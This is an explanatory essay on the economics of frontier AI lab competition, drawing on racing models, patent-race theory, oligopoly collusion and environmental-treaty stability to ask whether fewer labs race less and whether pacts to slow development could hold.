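The Harris School article is more hopeful about what a single lab can do. It says that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, competitors should respond by slowing down, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's results, rivals also slow down when one lab slows a lot, but not always when it slows a little. If a lab that is level with its rivals slows slightly, they slow too only if the prize is big enough relative to what each lab keeps anyway. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, any prize is big enough, but it must be more than three times that value with three labs, eight times with four, and fifteen times with five. One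 lab's slowdown is therefore more likely to spread in a small field, which supports the case for few contenders in a way its advocates seldom mention.

### If every lab publishes its findings at once

In Gan's model, there is no race if every lab publishes each capability finding as soon as it makes it, however many labs there are. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so one lab's research moves everyone forward and gives that lab no lead. With three labs, a lab's research brings it a third of the industry's gain in time and a third of the added danger, so the lab weighs the two as the whole group would. With seven labs, both fractions would be a seventh and the balance would be the same. The labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

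Publishing discoveries erases the lead. Armstrong and colleagues warn about sharing information on how strong each rival is, so their warning doesn't apply here.

Gan treats full, immediate publication as an ideal case. If a lab publishes late or keeps some research private, it has a head start, and part of the race returns. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings too. If scarce know-how limits the number of labs, publication would weaken that limit, because newcomers could read what only a few insiders now know. That would be harmless if the newcomers also published everything, but less so if they didn't.

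### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the promises into law would make them binding but would not change this.

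The accord could still lower the risk if audits led labs to do more safety work. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Labs respond by racing harder, increasing research from 50 percent of compute to the new maximum of 75 percent, which leaves none for customers. A common rule with the same 25 percent safety share lowers the risk to 4.1 percent.

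Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A one-quarter increase in productivity would lower the risk to 63 percent if labs kept their old pace, but they would speed up and bring the risk back to 66 percent.

These results support audits a little more than the verdict suggests. Five times as much safety research reduces the risk about as much as removing one of the three labs, and it requires no merger. But the accord doesn't oblige anyone to spend 25 percent on safety, and the model can't be used to judge whether the accord's audits would find anything.

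A lab can also avoid some of the trade-off between speed and safety by taking compute for safety from its customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies a single lab under a regulator that limits how much service customers lose. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without reducing capability research.

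### Where the results weaken

The clearest problem for the claim that fewer labs race less is that the table above holds the industry's total danger at a given research share fixed, however many labs there are. Adding a fourth lab therefore makes each of the other three less dangerous, but in reality OpenAI's models don't become safer when a competitor opens.

Gan also models the case in which each lab carries a fixed danger of its own. By his formula, the hurdle is then about 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so labs can become slightly more careful as the field grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five in his calibrated cases, because each brings its own danger. In this version, the main advantage of a small field is that there are fewer labs where something can go wrong.

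If the stretch takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs settle on spending half their compute on research. With a nine-month stretch, a lab whose rivals spend half would do better to spend either almost nothing or as much as it can. The model then fails to reproduce the assumed starting point, but this doesn't mean that the race disappears. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of adjusting it, three labs race at the 95 percent maximum.

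The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed race. In his lower case, where the chance is 25 percent, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8 percent, but there is much less risk to remove.

The two papers make different assumptions about where a new lab's resources come from. In the fixed-pool result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a new lab takes resources from existing labs, as when a team of researchers leaves to found a company. In Gan's model, it brings its own chips, as a rich newcomer would. More labs mean more danger in both, so the finding doesn't depend on where the resources come from. But both papers also assume a large prize for being ahead and a catastrophe that hurts everyone, and the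 finding depends heavily on those assumptions.

Neither paper estimates anything from data on real labs, and neither has been through journal peer review. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues released theirs as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in May 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all the output. In his model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so it can't speed up when a rival gets close or slow down when it pulls ahead.

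Competition can even delay releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release a risky AI product. If being first brings a large advantage, firms release too early, and this is more likely when their systems are similar. But a firm may also wait and learn from what goes wrong for its rivals. Fewer firms then enter than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

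## Small leads and close rivals as a cause of racing

In Gan's model, all the labs start level, so it can show how a third or fourth lab affects a race but not how a lead does. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether close rivals try hardest, starting with firms racing for a patent.

### Why level rivals try hardest

Suppose two firms are racing for a patent. A firm has a 50 percent chance of winning if it is level with its rival, 80 percent if it is one step ahead and 95 percent if it is two steps ahead. When the firms are level, the one that takes the next step has an 80 percent chance and the other has 20 percent, a difference of 60 percentage points. When one firm is already a step ahead, its chance rises to 95 percent if it takes the next step and falls to 50 percent if its rival does, a difference of only 45 points.

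Effort also costs money, which discourages the laggard more than the leader. The laggard's next step only brings it into a level contest, which is expensive, while the leader's next step nearly ends the expensive part of the race. If a level contest costs each firm 10, the step is worth 55 to the leader and 35 to the laggard.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, proved that in races with many steps and some luck, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that even a tiny lead makes the follower quit if the firms can see each other's progress and no single discovery can overturn the lead. The follower quits because the leader can match any increase in its effort. It stays in the race if it can jump ahead with one discovery or make progress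 unseen.

Most markets have no finish line, but a close rival can still spur firms to innovate. Aghion, Harris, Howitt and colleagues (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, studied firms that innovate to escape a neck-and-neck rival. Suppose competition is so fierce that level firms earn 5 each, while a leader earns 50 and a follower nothing. A level firm then gains 45 by pulling ahead, and a follower gains only 5 by drawing level. If competition is milder, so that level firms earn 25 each, a leader 50 and a follower 10, those gains are 25 and 15. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and followers less. Aghion and other co-authors later found support for this in British firms' patents. Competition did more to encourage innovation in industries whose firms were technologically close.

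These results are about effort, which is not always harmful racing. A firm that improves its product quickly to escape a rival may benefit its customers. The patent models also leave out the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone, which is the reason to worry about haste in AI.

### A safety threshold that moves

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, and Andrew Koh add such a disaster in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises by itself at a speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. While the more capable firm is above it, disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove that danger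 until the threshold has caught up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh mostly look for Markov perfect equilibria. In these, each firm follows a rule that depends only on the current position, and neither could do better by switching rules at any position, even one the firms never reach. They compare two rules. Under the racing rule, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing rule, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, firms that are level stay on the safety threshold once they are on it, and a leader decides whether to wait for its rival.

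The calculation is simplest if the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Both firms discount future profits at a rate r and start at the threshold.

- If they pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β). For each dollar of current yearly profit, a firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- If they race, profits grow at the full α − β, but each year also brings the danger λ. A firm's future profits are worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

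Pacing is worth at least as much as racing once the hazard the firms avoid, λ, reaches the growth they give up, (1 − g)(α − β).

Racing can still be an equilibrium above that point. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and the rival does not slow in return. So the leader gains from slowing only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

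The table uses invented rates (α = 0.30, β = 0.20, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15), which put the two cutoffs at 5 and 15 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which rule can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Either |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Either |
| 16% | 10 | 4.8 | Pacing |

At 6 or 10 percent, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows until its rival catches up, sees the rival keep racing, and then races again. It ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That is a small loss for testing a rival's intentions, though it would differ with other numbers.

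If rivalry is fiercer, with β at 0.28 instead of 0.20, each firm's gains come mostly at the other's expense, and pacing together beats racing together once the hazard reaches just 1 percent. The upper cutoff stays at 15 percent. Close competitors therefore have more to gain from joint restraint, but no less reason to race if they expect their rivals to.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 1 and 3 percent at g = 0.9. When the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate.

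### A long lead can be worth racing for

The follower in this model never gives up, because catching up brings it to the position where both firms can pace. If the leader waits at the threshold, the follower closes the gap and the leader loses the extra profit from its lead. With the rates in the table and a hazard of 6 percent, the leader waits only if its lead is less than about half a year of work at full speed. At 10 percent, it waits if its lead is at most 2.7 years. With a longer lead, it races to stay ahead.

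*Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite result, with the leader taking more care the further ahead it is. The race in that model ends when somebody wins, so a leader can give up some of its lead to take precautions and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody ever wins and the leader earns money for as long as it stays ahead, which is closer to today's AI market.

With a hazard of 10 percent, firms that are level will wait through a pause of up to about 3.2 years while the threshold catches up, so being close is not enough to cause a race.

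### Models that rivals cannot see

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. But labs use new models internally before releasing them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also covers the case where a firm's capability stays hidden for a fixed time.

A firm that abandons pacing can then race unseen until it releases its first faster model. If that delay is a year and safe development runs at half speed, the firm builds a lead of half a year. Its rival races too once it finds out, but the lead remains. With the rates in the table, pacing holds only if the delay is no more than about a year at a hazard of 6 percent, or 5.8 years at 10 percent. These limits are long because the invented profits change slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be about five weeks and seven months.

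Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. But if there is any delay, mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator based at the company.

### Closeness against number

In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never start again, and stopping removes all further danger. A firm continues as long as the proportional increase in its profit from more capability exceeds the hazard. If profits depend on market share, the largest firms have the least left to gain.

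Suppose a year's work raises a firm's profit by 40 percent multiplied by the share of the market it doesn't yet hold. Two firms with equal shares each lack half the market, so they gain 20 percent a year and stop, at the latest, when the hazard reaches 20 percent. A firm with 90 percent of the market, whose rival has already stopped, gains 4 percent and stops at a hazard of 4 percent. With three equal firms the limit is 27 percent, and with five it is 32 percent. Going from a dominant leader to two equal firms therefore multiplies the limit by five, while going from two equal firms to five raises it by 60 percent. On these numbers, how close the firms are matters more than how many there are, though the number of firms still matters.

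The result depends on each firm seeing at once when another stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that the logic extends to any number of firms, because the last one left would rather stop, the one before it knows this, and so on back to the first. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is willing to stop at all. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster, and faster detection can make an early stop harder because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. This analysis covers only two firms, but stopping would presumably be harder with more. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, a lab with five rivals can be only 59 percent sure that all of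 them are.

Both papers imply that a big enough danger restrains firms, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches the opposite result. Two players decide when to deploy an AGI that gives the first nearly everything and the second nearly nothing, and a failed deployment by either ruins both. Say the prize is 100 and the chance of failure is 20 percent. If each player loses 500 in a failure, going first is worth 80 − 100 = −20, and letting the rival go first is worth −100. If each loses 5,000, the values are −920 and −1,000. The difference is 80 in both cases, so a worse disaster gives neither player a reason to wait. Tan also expects that smaller disasters, the "warning shots" some people hope for, would not slow the race.

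Tan assumes that a rival will go ahead even if a lab holds back, because his race is already under way, while Fudenberg and Koh let the rival stop in response. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable if players choose before a race starts and the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Labs that still sell competing products and watch each other's releases seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Tan's model would fit better if one of these labs came to believe that its rival was about to win for good.

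### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

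The seven-week figure measures how long a model stays in first place. A lab can stay there longer by replacing its own model, as OpenAI did with o1 in December 2024. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one lab to another.

Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch's table of models puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.3 to 161.0, with margins of error several points wide. Epoch estimates that the frontier is rising by 14 points a year, so a gap of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress.

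The gap had widened a little by September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a lead of about seven weeks at the trend rate. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

On another index, by Artificial Analysis (2026), those two models were tied on 9 September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later took first place and then lost it to Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 17 November OpenAI was back in second place with GPT-6.2 Astra, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. All three labs had therefore been first or joint first in little more than two months. On a different set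 of tests, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Trailing labs have kept competing, although the simplest patent-race theory predicts they would give up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier since January 2026. One possible reason, from the 1983 paper, is that followers stay in the race when they can jump ahead or make progress unseen.

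The leading labs are close, but that by itself doesn't show that they hurry because of each other. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Other models improved by 6 points a year, so a new technique accounts for at least part of the faster pace. Racing could also be what keeps the labs close. These scores cover only released models, so a lab's real lead may be longer or shorter than its public one.

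### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The labs' own safety rules give more direct evidence of how they think about rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

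Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This matches the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which only a clear leader takes full care. If a lead of seven weeks is not significant, the condition for pausing would rarely have been met since early 2024.

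OpenAI's clause permits racing but doesn't show that any has happened. Evidence of racing would be a decision that a lab made sooner, or with less testing, because of a rival. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so there should be a public record if it uses the clause. Anthropic's change is somewhat stronger evidence, because rivals' positions affected what the company was willing to promise. But the change doesn't show that any test was skipped, since a lab may keep taking precautions that it no longer promises to take.

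At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh read the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. That would place the labs in the middle rows of the table, where pacing and racing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each lab expects the others to do. But neither man gave anything up by saying so, and the leader of a lab that meant to race regardless could have given the same answer.

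## What the economics of oligopoly says about agreements among few firms

Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause that every rival joined, but neither can bring one about alone. Companies that sell the same product have a similar problem. They would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but each can earn still more by undercutting the others. Economists' work on how sellers restrain each other in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, is the main theoretical reason to expect that a few labs could agree more easily than many. It applies to AI only in part, because a pact between labs would govern the speed or care of research instead of prices.

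### Catching a cheat

Any group of sellers earns the most by acting as a single monopolist, so large groups have as much reason to collude as small ones. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that large groups fail at it because their agreements are harder to police. A member of a price agreement profits by secretly cutting its price, but loses the advantage once its rivals notice and match the cut. The agreement therefore depends on how well its members can detect cheating.

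A firm seldom sees a rival's secret price cut, but it can see its own customers leave. Some customers leave even when no rival has cut prices, so the firm has to judge whether it has lost more than chance would explain. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which you expect to lose 30% of rounds. Losing 20 of 50 rounds may be chance, but if you lose 400 of 1,000 you will suspect the die is loaded.

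Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could win before its rivals grew suspicious. In the table, each seller has ten regular customers, who each have a 90 percent chance of buying from it again. The gains are percentages of a seller's normal sales, and the last column multiplies the gain from one rival by the number of rivals.

| Sellers | Undetected gain from each rival | Undetected gain from all rivals |
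|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 23% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 29% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 49% |

With more rivals, a firm that cheats on an agreement can take a little business from each without alarming any of them. Rivals can partly fix this by pooling their records. If the other nine sellers in the last row did so, the cheat's gain would fall from 49 to 29 percent. But pooling costs more in a larger group, and the cheat may be one of the firms pooling records.

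A lab that breaks an agreement to limit its pace of development may win no customers until it releases a better model, and by then it has been cheating for months. Stigler expected agreements to hold best when buyers fully report the prices they are offered, as governments do when they open sealed bids in public. An AI agreement would need a similar source of information, such as inspectors who can see how a lab is using its chips, though Stigler thought even inspecting a seller's accounts gave only limited assurance.

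He also applied the theory to agreements on things other than price. Rivals must be able to identify a policy that is best for all of them, and to notice when one of them departs from it. He gave lobbying for a favourable law as an example of a clear common policy and "directions of research" as an example of a vague one. A promise to develop AI more slowly is also vague. A limit on the computing power used in any one training run is much clearer, though computing power may be a poor measure of danger.

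Stigler's own data showed only a small effect from the number of firms. Newspapers' advertising rates were about 5 percent above the expected level in cities with one evening paper and 5 percent below it in cities with two. Radio stations' rates were about 5 percent lower in counties with twice as many stations. Across 17 industries, profits were unrelated to concentration until the four largest firms held about 80 percent of output or the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, reached 0.25. Four equal firms have an index of 0.25, and six have 0.17. Stigler called this evidence fairly favourable to his theory but not strong support for it.

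### How patient the firms must be

Firms can also restrain each other without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. Whether this works depends on how much firms value future profits. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. At an interest rate of 25 percent per period, δ is 0.8.

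*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the condition under which n identical firms that sell the same product and set prices can keep those prices high. In the model, the firms together earn 1 per period while prices stay high. If any firm undercuts the others, they all charge cost from then on and earn nothing.

- A firm that keeps to the high price earns 1/n in every period. The total value is (1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (1/n)/(1 − δ).
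- A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market for one period and earns 1, then nothing.

Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold, called the critical discount factor, rises with n because a firm in a larger group has more business to take from rivals and a smaller share to lose. The higher the threshold, the harder restraint is to sustain.

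The result is different if firms choose how much to produce and the market then sets the price. A firm that raises its output lowers the price and can't take its rivals' sales. The punishment for cheating is also milder, because firms still earn something under ordinary competition. In general, the critical discount factor is the cheating profit minus the collusive profit, divided by the cheating profit minus the competitive profit, a formula that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also derives. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on cartels, uses straight-line demand. In suitable units, a firm there earns 1/(4n) by colluding, (n + 1)²/(16n²) in the period when it cheats, and 1/(n + 1)² after the cartel breaks down. The critical discount factor is then (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

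| Firms | Critical discount factor, setting prices | Critical discount factor, setting quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Ten quantity-setting firms need no more patience for full restraint than four price-setting ones. Quantity-setters too impatient for full restraint can still settle for a smaller cut in output, whereas the identical price-setters in the example get either full restraint or none. A larger group of quantity-setters may therefore show less restraint rather than none.

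Several labs have sold similar models side by side while the top position changed every few weeks, so a lab that sped up would probably win only some of its rivals' business. If so, the quantity-setting column is the better guide, and going from three labs to six matters less than the more familiar formula suggests. Labs would resemble the price-setters if all their customers moved to the best model at once.

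### The time it takes to respond

In these formulas, a period is the time a cheat can profit before its rivals respond. Suppose price-setting firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If rivals respond within a month, up to 126 firms can sustain the high price. The limit falls to 11 firms if they take a year and to four if they take three years. The number of firms therefore matters most where cheating takes a long time to detect, and good monitoring can make up for a larger group.

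Bad luck makes agreements harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market in which each firm sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether a rival has undercut it. The firms must sometimes fight a price war when nobody has cheated, because otherwise a cheat could always blame bad luck. If demand vanishes in a fifth of all periods, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.625 to sustain collusion, instead of 0.5. If it vanishes in half of them or more, they can't sustain collusion however patient they are. Labs would have the same trouble interpreting a rival's sudden improvement, which could come from a secret training run or from a good idea.

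*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) proves that firms in a very large oligopoly can become unable to sustain limits on output when they see only a market price that random shocks also move. This is because one firm's extra output is too small to notice. The result matters when comparing three firms with a thousand, but probably not when comparing three with seven.

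For AI, the time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during the pact. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause, where monitoring costs money and either side could advance in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the sooner a cheat could reach the frozen frontier. The pact holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each side gains from cooperating. In the paper's example, it holds until month 18.9. Verified safety research, matched on both sides, extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The months depend on the example, but the mechanism should apply to companies as well as countries.

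### Unequal members and outsiders

Now suppose that two price-setting firms, instead of being alike, differ in how much they can produce. The larger one gains more by undercutting because it can serve more customers, and it has less to fear from its smaller rival's retaliation. In one of the cases Ivaldi and colleagues work out, the critical discount factor equals the larger firm's share of total capacity. If one firm has three times the other's capacity, the factor is 0.75, the same as for four equal firms.

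The lab with the most chips is in a similar position, since it would gain the most by leaving an agreement and could best withstand its rivals' response. The usual remedy is to give the stronger firm a larger share of the profits. In an agreement on the pace of AI development, this might mean letting the leader keep its lead, which trailing labs would dislike.

Firms also differ in patience. With three price-setters and equal shares, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to cooperate. If two have discount factors of 0.8, they will accept as little as 20 percent of the market each. This leaves 60 percent for the third, which will then cooperate if its discount factor is at least 0.4. A lab that must show results before its next funding round might be the impatient firm, and it is unclear what the others could offer it in place of market share.

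The threat of entry weakens a pact by reducing the future profits its members can expect from it. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that, with probability μ in each period, an outsider enters and drives the price down to cost. Two incumbents then need a discount factor of at least 1/(2 − μ) to sustain collusion. If μ is one half, this is 0.67, the same as for three firms with no threat of entry. They conclude that collusion can't last without barriers to entry.

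A pause among the leading labs would also give outsiders time to catch up, and the best open-weight models are only about four months behind. But Gan argues that a leader that pauses would stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because followers advance partly by copying the leader and have less to copy as the gap closes. Cheikbossian and Mahenc model a group of weaker firms that cooperate while a more efficient rival stays out. They find that cooperation gets harder as the group grows and as its cost disadvantage increases.

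Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found that the European Commission's merger decisions treated tacit collusion as a rare danger, largely confined to markets with two firms of similar size. Laboratory experiments fit the same pattern. But Davies and Olczak (2008) found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very unequal size. Cartel members can talk, divide up customers and check each other's books, which probably explains much of the difference. Prosecuted cartels aren't a representative sample, though, because larger cartels have more members who might confess and so may be caught more often.

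A public pact between labs would resemble a cartel more than tacit collusion, because the labs could negotiate terms and admit inspectors, so six or seven members would not be too many. But antitrust law restricts explicit agreements most heavily.

### When one win ends the contest

Retaliation deters a firm only if it expects to be in business later. Rao (2015), in *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly*, adds a probability α that the market ends after any given period. The critical discount factor, which is the least weight firms can put on future profits and still sustain collusion, becomes (1 − 1/n)/(1 − α). With a 20 percent chance of ending, two firms need a discount factor of 0.63, three need 0.83 and four need 0.94. Five need 1, so they must value future profits as highly as present ones. Collusion is impossible once α exceeds 1/n. This is a strong argument for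 a small field if people expect AI to produce a sudden, decisive winner.

Ivaldi and colleagues get the same formula for two firms when an innovation may drive one of them out of the market. In these models, cheating does not change the chance that the market ends. A lab that broke a pact on pace would do so to raise its own chance of winning, which is a greater temptation. Suppose the final prize is worth 50 years of the industry's present profits, and cheating raises a lab's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points. Cheating is then worth five years of industry profits. With three equal labs and a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a lab's share of future profits under the pact is worth 3.3 years of industry profits, so the threat of losing that share would not deter it from cheating.

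The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. Larger, less frequent auctions raised the reward for undercutting in each one and postponed the next chance to retaliate. If AI training runs are large, infrequent bets, they would similarly make agreements among labs harder to sustain.

An agreement also depends on whether rivals can undo the gain from cheating. If a firm builds a factory in breach of an agreement, its rivals can't reverse that. Ivaldi and colleagues cite an analysis of the paper industry by Kai-Uwe Kühn, who found no scope for collusion on capacity when demand is constant and factories never wear out. If factories wear out or demand grows fast enough, firms have to keep building, so rivals can retaliate. Frontier models have gone out of date within months, so a lab that cheated once would have to keep cheating to stay ahead. A system that could improve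 itself or lock in its owner's position would be more like a factory that never wears out, because a single breach could give a lasting lead.

Agreements can also unravel when firms know the end date. In the last period there is no retaliation to fear, so everyone cheats. Everyone expects this, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A pact that expires in a given month avoids this problem if the labs will still be competing afterwards and can still retaliate. The problem arises if they all expect a decisive system by a certain date. Even then, restraint unravels only if hurrying is each lab's best choice whatever its rivals do. That isn't the case in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, where each firm would rather keep pacing as long as its rival does.

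Labs have a reason for restraint that sellers in a price cartel don't, because a catastrophe would hurt the labs themselves, while a cartel hurts its customers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this to agreements between states, which are more stable when defecting first adds less to a state's chance of winning and when the agreement does more to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that, under fairly general assumptions, the threat that all firms will race later can make them pace themselves now.

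Ivaldi and colleagues nevertheless judged collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because rivals can't easily observe research and its results are uncertain and arrive late. They meant tacit collusion, and under a formal agreement inspectors could make research easier to observe. But the economists who give the best reasons to expect restraint in small groups expect it least in research.

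### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Economists who study cartels mostly ask whether members will keep to an agreement, while those who study environmental treaties also ask who will join. A country outside a pollution treaty gets cleaner air without paying for it, and there is no world government to make it sign. Finus (2008) traces the modern literature on these treaties to papers from around 1990, including work by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and by Scott Barrett. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett examined treaties that hold only because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, and found that they can do little when many countries share the resource.

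A simple version with labs shows why. Each lab chooses an amount of care, q. Each unit of care by any lab adds 1 to every lab's payoff, because it makes a shared disaster less likely, but taking care lowers a lab's own payoff by q²/2. A lab acting alone chooses q = 1, while a pact of k labs that maximises its members' joint payoff chooses q = k for each member.

If one member leaves a pact of four, it lowers its own care from 4 to 1, and the remaining three each lower theirs from 4 to 3. Total care falls by 6, so the leaver loses 6, but its own cost of care falls from 8 to 0.5. That saves it 7.5, so it leaves. In a pact of three, a leaver saves 4 and loses 4, so it has no reason to leave. Pacts of more than three are unstable however many labs there are.

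| Labs in the industry | Labs in the largest stable pact | Share of the possible gain the pact achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 7 | 3 | 24% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |

This example favours a small field more clearly than the cartel formulas do. If there are three labs, all three can sign a pact and keep it. If there are seven, three sign and the other four do better by staying out. Each member then gets 8.5 and each outsider 12.5. Each lab would get 6.5 with no pact and 24.5 if all seven cooperated.

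A threat to abandon the pact if anyone leaves would work if the labs believed it. Suppose all seven sign and one leaves. The other six would get 6.5 each by abandoning the pact and 19 each by keeping it, so they would keep it, and the leaver would get 36.5 instead of 24.5. For this reason, Barrett's second model, a repeated game, allows only punishments that the parties would not prefer to renegotiate. Labs in a real pact might have the same difficulty, because racing in response to one lab's haste would endanger them all.

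Large pacts can be stable in richer versions of the model, but often only when there is little to gain from them. When the possible gain is large, members take on heavy obligations, so a member saves a lot by leaving. Eichner and Pethig, in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*, confirm that the basic model allows at most three signatories, and find that much larger treaties can be stable when countries trade. Karp and Simon calculate how far costs must fall to support a treaty of any given size. This suggests that labs could enlarge a pact by sharing safety research, if that research makes care cheaper. The basic model fails to predict the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, which nearly every country joined.

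An AI pact is harder to keep than a pollution treaty in one respect, because a lab that stays out enjoys the added safety and can also take its careful rivals' customers. Outsiders may slow down too, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab alone adopts the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

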